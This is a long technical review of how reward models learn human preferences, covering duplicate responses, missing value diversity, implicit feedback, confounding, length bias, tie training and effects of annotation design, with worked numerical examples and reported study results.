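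Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding near-duplicate responses to a dataset can significantly change the scores that standard reward learning produces. They propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others in the dataset, and prove that near-duplicates then have little effect. In a case study with one prompt and language models as raters, duplicates changed the ordinary reward model significantly more than the reweighted one. The method needs a measure of similarity, and it's not obvious which to use. For example, two answers that differ only by the word "not" are similar by most measures of text, but raters are unlikely to treat them as duplicates.

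Reweighting stops duplicates from deciding the outcome, but it doesn't establish which mix of distinct responses is right. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) avoid the compromise by using a preference model that takes both responses as input. With enough data on each pair, the model would predict 55%, 60% and 90% in the example, whatever the mix, and Nash learning would then choose a. But if raters never compare b with c, the prediction for that pair has to come from similar pairs, and Munos and colleagues acknowledge that the model's accuracy still depends on how much data there is near the pair.

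It is harder to say how often the mix changes the outcome in practice. Xing found loops in votes from Chatbot Arena that were too large to be sampling noise. No single set of scores can fit those votes exactly, although a poor fit needn't put the wrong model first. Shirali and colleagues used 5,101 people's answers to a survey question about buying an electric car to estimate how much each political group would favour each of the four possible answers. Moving a fifth of the sampling weight from some answers to others changed which answer had the highest Borda count. The comparisons came from a model of choice rather than from people. The shift in weight is fairly large, but no larger than one would expect between two datasets collected for different purposes.

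### Responses that nobody gets to judge

A rater who would prefer a reply that mentions God can't choose one if every candidate is secular. The rater then chooses based on something else, such as length or tone, and the reward model learns that preference instead.

In their five-country survey, Zhang and colleagues tested how common this is. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, each with four responses to choose from. One was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers curated the other three, two from opposite ends of a scale of values and one from the middle. The main analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to one on individual autonomy ("self-expression").

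The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used a judge built on GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. The judge placed 80% to 91% of the curated responses correctly. The models' English answers were nearly all secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of participants scored within the range these answers covered. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' Hindi answers leaned the other way.

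Developers usually generate candidate responses by running a model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four responses this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained one that emphasised survival. Increasing the randomness didn't reliably help, since a model can phrase the same outlook in many ways. If the draws were independent and all prompts were alike, a 15% chance in four draws would mean that about 4% of responses were traditional. A developer would then need about 23 draws per prompt for a 60% chance of getting one.

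Pukdee and colleagues use *connectivity* to describe what such a dataset lacks. For any two reward models, one can measure how much their score gaps differ on the training comparisons, relative to how much their scores differ on the responses that matter later. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of reward models that training could produce. If the data contain no traditional responses, two reward models can agree on every training comparison while one scores traditional responses very high and the other scores them very low. Connectivity is then zero, and the choice between the two depends entirely on the assumptions built into the model.

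Pukdee and colleagues measured connectivity in four public datasets by training simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each and testing every model on general instructions from UltraFeedback, one of the four. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety, had low connectivity to the test and reached about 74% and 75% accuracy. SHP had the highest connectivity and reached 78%. UltraFeedback came second on connectivity but reached 82%, which they attribute to its larger score gaps. The results suggest that higher connectivity goes with higher accuracy, but four datasets that differ in many other ways can't establish much, and the less connected of the two safety datasets produced slightly higher accuracy.

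### Asking for different responses

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which the presence of one kind of response in a set makes others of that kind less likely. Their prompt asks a single model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values, and it doesn't mention the two scales. With this prompt, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%.

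They then tested whether the extra variety improves learning. They made three versions of the training data from PRISM's prompts. One had responses drawn independently from a single Llama model, one had negatively correlated responses from the same model, and one kept PRISM's original responses from 21 models. The GPT-4o judge marked the preferred response in each set according to one of the four values. The researchers adapted two sizes of Llama to each version, by prompting with examples and by three kinds of training, including direct preference optimisation.

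With either set of independently drawn responses, the adapted models expressed the chosen value better than the original models only about as often as chance. With negatively correlated responses, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Learning improved even for secular and self-expressive values, which had never been scarce, because training data can show that somebody prefers secular replies only if it includes cases where they rejected another kind.

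These win rates measure whether a preference can be learned at all, not whether people would be satisfied with the result. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so a model could do well by learning what the judge counts as traditional values. On a hand-labelled sample of PRISM comparisons, the judge matched the hand labels 86% of the time for the first scale and 78% for the second. Each simulated rater also consistently favoured one value, whereas a real population would want several, and a single reward model would still have to pool them.

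The Community Alignment dataset uses the method for the first turn of each conversation, with three negatively correlated responses and one ordinary one. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on the same set of responses. But adding new kinds of response also changes the mix of pairs, which can change how the reward model ranks the responses that were already there. The method also finds only the differences that a language model produces when asked for diverse values, so raters who want a shorter answer or a joke may still not find one.

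### When satisfied people stay silent

Paid raters usually have to answer every question, but feedback from ordinary users often comes from things they do for other reasons, such as copying a response into a document. Researchers call this *implicit feedback*. It is plentiful and cheap to collect, but it is hard to interpret a response that nobody copied.

Suppose a chatbot's factual and conversational answers each satisfy 80% of readers. Satisfied readers copy 60% of the factual answers, perhaps for their notes, but only 5% of the conversational ones. Dissatisfied readers copy nothing. Overall, readers copy 48% of factual answers and 4% of conversational ones. A reward model trained on the copy log, with every uncopied response counted as a failure, will estimate that factual answers are twelve times as likely to satisfy readers.

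That error does limited harm if it varies only between kinds of prompt, because the policy doesn't control what people ask. It matters more when responses to the same prompt differ in how easy they are to reuse. Say a user asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend. A ready-made apology satisfies 60% of such users, and 60% of those copy it. A thoughtful reply satisfies 80%, and 5% of those copy it. Users therefore copy the apology 36% of the time and the thoughtful reply 4% of the time, so training the chatbot on copied responses pushes it toward writing apologies.

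The data are missing not at random, since a dissatisfied reader never leaves a copy. They can still be corrected if the developer knows how readily satisfied people copy each response. Let s(x) be the share of readers whom response x satisfies, and e(x) the chance that a satisfied reader copies it, known as the *propensity*. Then

chance of a copy = s(x) × e(x), and so s(x) = chance of a copy / e(x)

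*Inverse-propensity weighting* divides the observed rates by the propensities, which gives the correct rate of 80% for both factual answers (48%/0.6) and conversational answers (4%/0.05). Each copied factual answer counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.7, satisfied readers, and each copied conversational answer counts as 20.

The same substitution works in training. If the developer knew whether each reader was satisfied (S = 1) or not (S = 0), the loss for a predicted satisfaction ŝ would be

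−S ln ŝ − (1 − S) ln(1 − ŝ)

Because S enters this expression only as a multiplier, the developer can replace it with C/e(x), where C is 1 for a copied response and 0 otherwise, without changing the average loss. But individual terms can be extreme. A copied conversational answer has C/e = 20, which gives the second part of the loss a weight of −19. Such extreme terms also make estimates noisy. With 1,000 readers of each kind of answer, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points for factual answers and 24 for conversational ones. If satisfied people never copy a certain kind of response, there is no overlap, and no weight can recover the missing approval.

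Finding the propensity is harder. A copying rate of 4% could mean that 80% of readers are satisfied and 5% of those copy, or that 10% are satisfied and 40% of those copy. The log would be identical in both cases. A developer could tell them apart by asking a random sample of readers whether the response satisfied them, as long as enough of them reply.

### Estimating satisfaction and silence together

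In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate both quantities from the log alone. Their method, ImplicitRM, sorts cases into four groups by whether the reader was satisfied and whether the reader was "active", meaning ready to copy a satisfactory response. The last two columns show the method's formulas applied to the example above, using the true rates.

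| Group | Satisfied? | Active? | Copied? | Share of uncopied factual answers | Share of uncopied conversational answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 23% | 1% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 62% | 79% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 15% | 20% |

Only the first group leaves a trace. An uncopied response could belong to any of the other three, so ImplicitRM gives it a probability of belonging to each. With t for the chance that a reader is active, the probability that an uncopied response satisfied its reader is

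s(1 − t) / (1 − st)

One small neural network estimates s from the prompt and response, and another estimates t. At each step, the method calculates the group probabilities from the current estimates, then trains both networks as if those probabilities were correct. A copied response counts as fully satisfactory, and an uncopied conversational answer in the example would count as 79% satisfactory. The average over all conversational answers is then 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 0.80, which matches the true 80%.

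Wang and colleagues prove that the loss for the satisfaction network is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. This condition is hard to meet because calculating those probabilities requires the quantities the method is trying to learn. Suppose the networks start from the wrong explanation of the conversational data, with 10% of readers satisfied and 40% active. An uncopied response then counts as 6.25% satisfactory, so the average is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 10%, the same rate the method started with. This happens with any two rates whose product is 4%. With many different prompts and responses, the networks may find patterns that favour one explanation, but that depends on how satisfaction and activity vary with the text, and copies alone aren't enough to check whether that explanation is correct.

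The proof of the method's objective also assumes that, for a given prompt and response, whether a user is active is independent of whether they are satisfied. This would fail if programmers liked a piece of code more than other readers did and were also more likely to copy useful code. The method further assumes that copying always means approval, but people also copy answers to correct or mock them.

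On three public datasets, ImplicitRM predicted the true labels better than 15 alternatives. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating every unmarked response as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
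| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Wang and colleagues tested a version of the correction designed for explicit ratings, which still treats silence as dislike, so the weak results in the second row don't count against the version derived above. Most of ImplicitRM's strongest competitors allow for satisfied people among the silent ones but assume that they are equally common everywhere. Some of these methods had smaller average errors than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, despite their lower R². ImplicitRM's advantage over treating silence as dislike was largest when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when one satisfied case in ten produced feedback, and 0.10 when nine in ten did.

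The improvement also appeared in trained policies. A Qwen2.5 model trained with the simplest reward model gave safe responses to 84% of the prompts in HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, according to an AI judge. The figure was 93% with ImplicitRM's rewards and 91% with the best alternative tested.

But the copying in these experiments was simulated. Wang and colleagues took datasets with explicit ratings, split the ratings at the median into satisfied and dissatisfied, and hid some of the satisfied cases at random. Satisfied cases were therefore equally likely to leave a trace whether the prompt was a factual question or a chat, so the test lacked the difference that motivates the method. When the researchers froze the network that estimates activity, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. They take this as evidence that activity varies between cases, but because the hiding was random,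 the drop may only show that the method needs a good estimate of the overall rate. A more convincing test would use a real log of copies and check the predictions against the answers of randomly chosen users.

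## When does a reward model mistake a correlation for a preference?

A reward model can learn something false about people's preferences even if raters judge every response and every satisfied reader gives feedback. The data show which choices people made for which prompts and responses, but developers need to know what people would choose if the prompts or responses were different. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to give shorter answers needs to know how users would react to the same answers made shorter. If the short answers in its data also tended to be careless, the company can't learn this from users' choices between short and long answers.

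*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this question as one of cause and effect, using statistical methods from medical trials. In a trial, patients receive a treatment and doctors record an outcome. In preference data, the treatment is the prompt and the two responses a rater sees, and the outcome is the rater's choice. Each rater has *potential outcomes*, the choices they would make if shown other prompts and responses, but the data contain only their choices about what they saw.

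Three conditions allow a developer to fill the gap:

- *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one the rater would make whenever shown that prompt and pair of responses. This fails if the choice also depends on which response came first and the data don't record the order.
- *No confounding*: what raters see is unrelated to how they would judge it.
- *Overlap*: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing in the data. If raters' traits matter, this has to hold for every kind of rater.

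If all three hold, then for any two responses y and y′

share of the population that would prefer y = share that did prefer y, among raters who saw y and y′

and the log-odds of that share give the true score gap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Some of the information can also come from other sources, such as data collected in several different settings.

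### When raters judge answers to their own prompts

On many services, the same user writes the prompt and chooses between two answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and have a stronger preference for technical answers.

Suppose experts are 20% of users but write 90% of the medical prompts. Offered a detailed answer and a short, plain one, 80% of experts and 30% of other users prefer the detailed one. Then

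share for detail in the data = 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

share for detail if all users judged = 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

The reward model learns a score gap of 1.10 in favour of detail, whereas the population's choices would give a gap of −0.41. Expertise is a confounder here. A representative sample of users, with exactly 20% experts, would leave the error unchanged, because the imbalance is in who judges the medical prompts.

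The 75% figure is correct for the people who currently ask medical questions, and a developer could rely on it if those users never changed. It becomes wrong once other people start asking. Suppose the company adds its chatbot to an app for hospital patients, and the experts' share of medical prompts drops to 30%. Then only 45% of the people asking prefer detail, but the reward model still predicts 75%. Fewer than half prefer detail whenever the experts' share is below 40%. Tests on data collected before the app's release would not reveal this error.

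If the company instead assigned prompts to users at random, experts would judge 20% of the medical prompts, and the data would show 40%. Expertise would still be hidden context, but it would no longer affect which prompts each user judges.

A company that records users' expertise can also correct the figures afterwards by weighting experts and other users to match their shares of the target population, 20% and 80%. This requires some medical prompts from both groups, and it assumes that the few non-experts who ask medical questions now resemble those who will ask later. They may differ if, for example, many of those asking now have a long illness, since people who do often learn the technical terms.

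Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, try to build this adjustment into direct preference optimisation. They use the raters' instructions as the confounder in one dataset and the Reddit community in another, and assume that the data include every confounder. Two details weaken the method. When the confounder has only a few values, they weight each value equally. In the medical example, this would give 55%, the figure for a population that is half experts. Their loss also pairs each recorded choice with every value of the confounder, instead of only the value for the person who made it. With enough medical data, a flexible model would minimise that loss by predicting 75% for both experts and non-experts, so the bias would remain.

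### Features that rarely come apart

Overlap would be nearly impossible if it required exact texts to recur, since hardly any prompt or response does. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that texts affect raters only through a limited set of features, such as topic, accuracy and tone. Under this assumption, a reward model can predict choices between new responses from past choices between responses with the same features, provided that the data contain all the combinations. Some combinations are rare, such as answers that are both complete and brief, or informal replies to questions about work.

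To measure what rare combinations cost, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each response from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. A formula stood in for the raters. It chose whichever response had the higher value of

¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

The researchers trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on sets of 15,000 comparisons, without showing them the responses' scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. Between training sets, they varied the correlation between the differences in the two scores. They then tested each model on new pairs like those it was trained on, and on shifted data in which every pair had one response that was more truthful and another that followed instructions better.

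| Correlation in training | Expected share of trade-offs in training | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The second column comes from a formula in the paper, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation and the differences follow a normal distribution. Only trade-offs show how much one feature matters relative to the other. In all other pairs, the same response wins whatever the weights, so at a correlation of 0.9 most pairs give no information about relative importance.

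A developer who looked only at familiar data would notice little, because accuracy stays near 68%. On the shifted data, the lead over guessing falls by almost half, from 14.5 points to 7.8. Trade-offs are somewhat harder even without any correlation, so the relevant comparison is down the last column. The correlations tested are realistic, since truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the loss as a shortage of information, which more data could in principle make up, but no amount of data would be enough if the two features always varied together.

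### When the rater's objective determines the prompt

In HH-RLHF, ordinary requests are mostly paired with the helpfulness objective and provocations with the harmlessness objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar asked whether a reward model could learn each objective well enough to apply it to the other kind of prompt, for instance by predicting which of two replies to a provocation someone who cares only about helpfulness would prefer.

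Using the version of the dataset with GPT-3.5's added labels, they varied how often objective and prompt type matched in 30,000 training comparisons. They compared three designs, all of which received the objective as an input:

- The basic model reads the text and the objective together.
- The two-headed model first extracts features from the text, then passes them to a separate scoring network for each objective.
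- The adversarial model adds a further network that tries to guess the objective from the extracted features. Training rewards the feature extractor for making that guess fail, which pushes it to discard information about the type of prompt.

The table gives their accuracy on mismatched cases.

| Matched share of training data | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
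| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 50% (prompts independent of objective) | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

With no mismatched cases in training, all three designs scored below 55% on them, compared with 64% to 68% on matched cases. The adversarial model did worst. When one training comparison in ten was mismatched, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, while the basic model's rose by only 1.0. Adversarial training therefore benefits more from a small amount of overlap, but it can't replace it. It also adds less than a point to the two-headed design's accuracy once prompts are independent of the objective.

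Real applications would be harder in one respect, because users don't state their objective. The labels for mismatched cases also came from GPT-3.5, whose errors limit how high any model could score. Discarding information about the prompt is also risky because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue elsewhere in the paper, the prompt often changes what counts as a good response. A summary should be more concise than a story, for example, but a reward model that no longer distinguished the two would score both by the same standard.

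### Do people like long answers, or good answers that are long?

Correlations between features can mislead a reward model even if all raters are alike and judge randomly chosen prompts. Length is the standard example. Longer answers often contain more useful material, so people may choose them without caring about length.

Suppose that the better of two responses is also the longer one in 75% of pairs, and that people choose the better response 80% of the time, whatever its length. The longer response then wins

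0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%

of comparisons. A reward model that recognised quality perfectly would still give length no weight, because the better response wins just as often when it is shorter. But suppose the model picks out the better response only 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to length. Length now tells it something about quality that it would otherwise miss. With unlimited data, the best-fitting scores add 0.65 for looking better and 0.47 for being longer. For two equally good responses, the model predicts that 62% of people will prefer the longer, when the true figure is 50%.

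Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study policies whose scores are weighted sums of features. They call a feature *spurious* if changing it, while holding fixed everything that determines quality, wouldn't change people's preferences. They identify two ways a spurious feature can gain weight in direct preference optimisation, at least while score gaps are small. Chosen responses may have more of it on average than rejected ones, or it may correlate with features that matter. Both are properties of the distribution the data come from, so collecting more of the same data doesn't remove the weight.

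By their theorem, this happens "generically", but there is an exception when the model recognises quality perfectly. In the example, chosen responses are longer on average and length goes with quality, yet the two effects cancel and the weight on length is zero. The bias survives unlimited data only if something else is wrong, such as a poor measure of quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect more data to help because they assume, among other conditions, that the model captures every feature that matters to raters.

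We can't tell from statistics on ordinary preference data how much of the apparent preference for length is real. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that chosen responses in HH-RLHF are barely longer on average than rejected ones, at 956 characters versus 940. Yet adding length as an input to a reward model raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 72% to 75%. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between length and reward for three open reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2, even though two of them were trained in ways meant to prevent length bias. Some of that correlation may be justified if the longer responses in the benchmark are better.

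In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, such as length, list formatting or jargon, while leaving the rest alone. Because rewriting can alter a text in other ways, they then rewrote the result to remove the feature and compared the two rewritten versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and four reward models scored them.

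People preferred the padded version in about a third of pairs, but the reward models scored it higher in 60%, reversing the direction of people's preference. The models favoured lists even more strongly, in 89.5% of pairs, but human judges favoured them at about the same rate. The models' scores for lists therefore mostly matched human preference, although a developer who looked only at those scores would have concluded that lists were the bigger problem. In a sample of the data used to train the models, people had also chosen the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one.

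The edits didn't always change only one feature. In the paper's example of padding, the edit adds phrases such as "muscular fortification" and a remark about cortisol levels to a plain sentence about exercise, so the judges may have disliked the jargon as well as the length. The judges were English-speaking crowdworkers in the US and UK, and other people may feel differently about lists.

A developer may not want to satisfy a preference even if people really have it. Moya and colleagues say that spurious features can influence raters and shouldn't determine a model's behaviour "by design", which is hard to reconcile with a definition in which changing those features leaves preferences the same. Researchers can use edited pairs to test whether people like lists, but whether a chatbot should write fewer lists than people like depends on the developer's goals.

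### Training on edited responses

Edited responses can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, added the feature to the rejected response, and kept that response labeled as rejected. After training on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of cases on average, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in rejected responses, so the models learn to penalize it even where people like it or don't mind it.

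Moya and colleagues propose *tie training*, which adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature, with each response winning half the time. For a tie with a score gap of Δ, the loss is

−½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

The slope of the loss on a tie is σ(Δ) − ½, which is about 0.12 for the length bonus of 0.47 in the example and zero once the bonus is gone. Ties don't change the weight on quality because the two responses are equal in quality. A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), makes ties by editing preferred responses. To save training time, it uses only the ties to which the model assigns the largest score gaps, since the model learns nothing from a tie it already scores as equal. These ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

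Tie training relies on someone's judgement that two responses are equally good, so it inherits any mistake in that judgement. The discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* concludes that tie training can't improve on the best available measure of quality, though it can reduce a model's reliance on worse ones. Using ties for padded answers teaches the model to be indifferent to padding, which most people in the experiment disliked, and using them for lists would remove a preference that people really have. Asking people to judge the edited pairs avoids both errors but costs more.

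Other remedies target length directly. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes datasets balanced by length, penalties for long answers, and reward models that learn separate scores for quality and length so that developers can discard the length score. According to the paper, such methods usually treat only one bias, which researchers have to identify first.

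Removing one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with an ordinary reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in a response. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues explain that when the model could no longer gain reward through length, training reinforced other features that the reward model favours.

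They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far. The developer has to examine responses from a policy trained on the corrected reward and measure features other than the one corrected. They found that none of 30 published works on such corrections reported this evidence. A correction can even fail on the feature it targets. In *One Bias After Another*, a length correction applied to data unlike the data it was fitted on raised one model's correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44.

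### Asking raters for their reasons

A choice alone doesn't show why the rater made it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest collecting short explanations along with choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, so a preference for that colour could explain the choices just as well as a preference for size.

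Their method, ReCouPLe, attaches a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and the reward model represents each robot movement as a vector φ in the same space. ReCouPLe then splits φ into two parts:

part aligned with the reason = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

remainder = φ − part aligned with the reason

Training makes the aligned part predict the choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both scores, so that features outside the stated reason can't explain the choice.

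The researchers trained reward models on picking up and placing cubes, then swapped the colours. For picking, a model trained without reasons and the strict version of ReCouPLe both ranked at least 95% of pairs correctly before the swap. Afterwards, the model trained without reasons fell to 60% and the strict version to 82%. A looser version reached only 63%. When only a quarter of the choices came with reasons, the strict version still reached 78%, so a developer might not need to ask for a reason every time. The benefit was less consistent with four tasks, where training with reasons raised accuracy after the swap from 71% to 77% for picking but lowered it from 91% to 86% for pulling.

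In these experiments, the larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, so the combined data contained both pairings of size and colour. If it had been red in every task, the network could have learned to represent redness along the direction for "larger", and the reasons would not have exposed the error. A reward model for text may be less vulnerable to this error, because pretraining already links words such as "longer" to properties of text, but the robot experiments don't test this.

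A program also generated the reasons, so they were always true. People may not know why they preferred a response, or may give a more respectable reason than the real one. A rater who was impressed by a confident tone might write that the answer was accurate, and ReCouPLe would then train the reward model to treat confidence as accuracy. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect.

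### What each remedy can separate

| Remedy | What it separates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of prompts | Who judges from what they judge | People judge a stranger's prompt as they would their own |
| Adjustment for recorded traits | The same, after the data are in | The data record every confounder, and each group judges each kind of prompt |
| Edited responses judged by people | One feature of a response from the others | The edit changes only that feature |
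| Ties | The same, without new judgements | The two versions are equally good |
| Recorded reasons | The feature that decided a choice from those that came with it | Raters know their reasons and report them honestly |

In the medical example, random assignment would show that 40% of users prefer the detailed answer, but not whether they like its extra facts or its technical terms. Editing the answers could separate the effects of the two, but if only the people who write medical prompts judged the edits, the result would still mostly reflect experts' preferences. A developer could combine both methods by sending edited medical answers to randomly chosen users and recording each user's expertise. The developer could then also recalculate the average whenever the mix of people asking changed.

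The experiment needn't be large, because judgements from 1,000 randomly chosen users would have a margin of error far smaller than the 35-point error from self-written prompts. A harder problem is that those users may not judge realistically. Someone who has never needed to know about a drug's side effects may prefer the short answer when rating responses to a stranger's question, but the detailed one after being prescribed the drug.

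## Do people's choices show what they want?

Users' choices can misrepresent what they want, even if a representative group judges every response. Their choices depend partly on how the screen presents the question, what they saw just before, and how carefully they read. People also sometimes choose things they would prefer not to choose.

### The same tweets on different screens

The experiment with hateful tweets, mentioned earlier as evidence that screen layout matters, had five designs. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the US through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one design. In every design, three people judged each of 3,000 tweets.

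| Design | Marked offensive | Marked hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

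Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen design is the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. When people went through all their tweets twice, they used each label less often if it came in the second round, perhaps because they were tired.

The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each design. When the models classified new tweets as offensive or not, the four trained on multi-screen labels agreed closely with one another, scoring 0.86 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The one-screen model agreed with them less, scoring 0.68 to 0.75. It was also slightly less accurate when tested against labels pooled from all five designs, at 77% compared with 79% to 80% for the others. This doesn't prove that the one-screen labels were worse, since four fifths of the pooled labels came from the other designs.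 Kern and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to establish which labels are correct.

The wording of the questions was kept constant. In opinion surveys, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Wording affects answers to questions about opinions more than answers to questions about facts.

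Adding a step to the rating task can also affect the ratings. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people completed an extra step intended to draw on their lived experience while rating scenarios for harm, and 44 rated the scenarios without it. The average harm rating was 3.12 with the step and 2.78 without it, and ratings of the same scenario varied more with the step. A developer might include the step to get raters' considered judgement, but would leave it out to get their first reactions.

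### Order and fatigue

A rater's answer can depend on the previous items. One rater for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise might have. Survey researchers call this a contrast effect. The opposite, an assimilation effect, occurs when one item makes the next seem more like it.

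Developers can reduce the harm by showing each rater the items in a different random order. Eckman and colleagues note that this doesn't remove order effects but prevents any one order from influencing everybody. A contrast effect then mostly adds random error, which shrinks as more people rate each text. Fatigue, however, can push all raters in the same direction, and random order only spreads the tired judgements evenly over the items without reducing the fatigue.

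Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, extend this worry to distress. Suppose that rested raters split evenly between a blunt reply and a soothing one, that 70% of distressed raters prefer the soothing one, and that distressed raters supply 40% of the judgements. The recorded share for the soothing reply is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58%

and hiring more people under the same working conditions leaves it at 58%. Checks that discard raters who disagree with the others won't help much if most of the raters are under the same strain. But this is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a plan for testing it rather than results. Most public evidence of psychological strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing chatbot responses.

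### What inattention does to the scores

When raters read carelessly, their choices depend less on quality. Xing describes this with a simple formula:

log-odds of choosing A over B = d + a × Δ

Here Δ is the difference between the scores the rater would give the two responses after careful thought, and a is the attention the rater gives the comparison, with zero meaning none. The default d covers anything that influences the choice regardless of Δ, such as a habit of picking the response on the left or the one in a familiar format.

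If every comparison gets the same attention and there are no defaults, inattention does little harm. With a = 0.5 for every comparison, the learned score gaps are half the size they should be, but the ranking is correct. In RLHF, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for differing from the starting model, so a developer can compensate by halving the penalty.

Uneven attention is worse, because raters can easily spot some differences, such as a spelling mistake, but have to work to find others, such as a false claim in fluent prose. There may then be no set of scores, one per response, that fits their choices, as in the earlier example where the second-best response came first. Even when the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices perfectly, its scores can be biased. For example, if raters give every confident-sounding response the same bonus, the model can treat that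 bonus as part of the response's quality.

The formula also has more unknowns than the data can determine. Suppose 55% of raters choose A over B, a log-odds of 0.2. The table gives three possible explanations and, for each, the share of raters who would choose A if they paid full attention and had no default.

| Explanation | Δ | a | d | Would choose A after careful thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
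| The responses are nearly equal | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 55% |
| A is much better, but few people notice | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 88% |
| B is better, but A looks more familiar | −1 | 1 | 1.2 | 27% |

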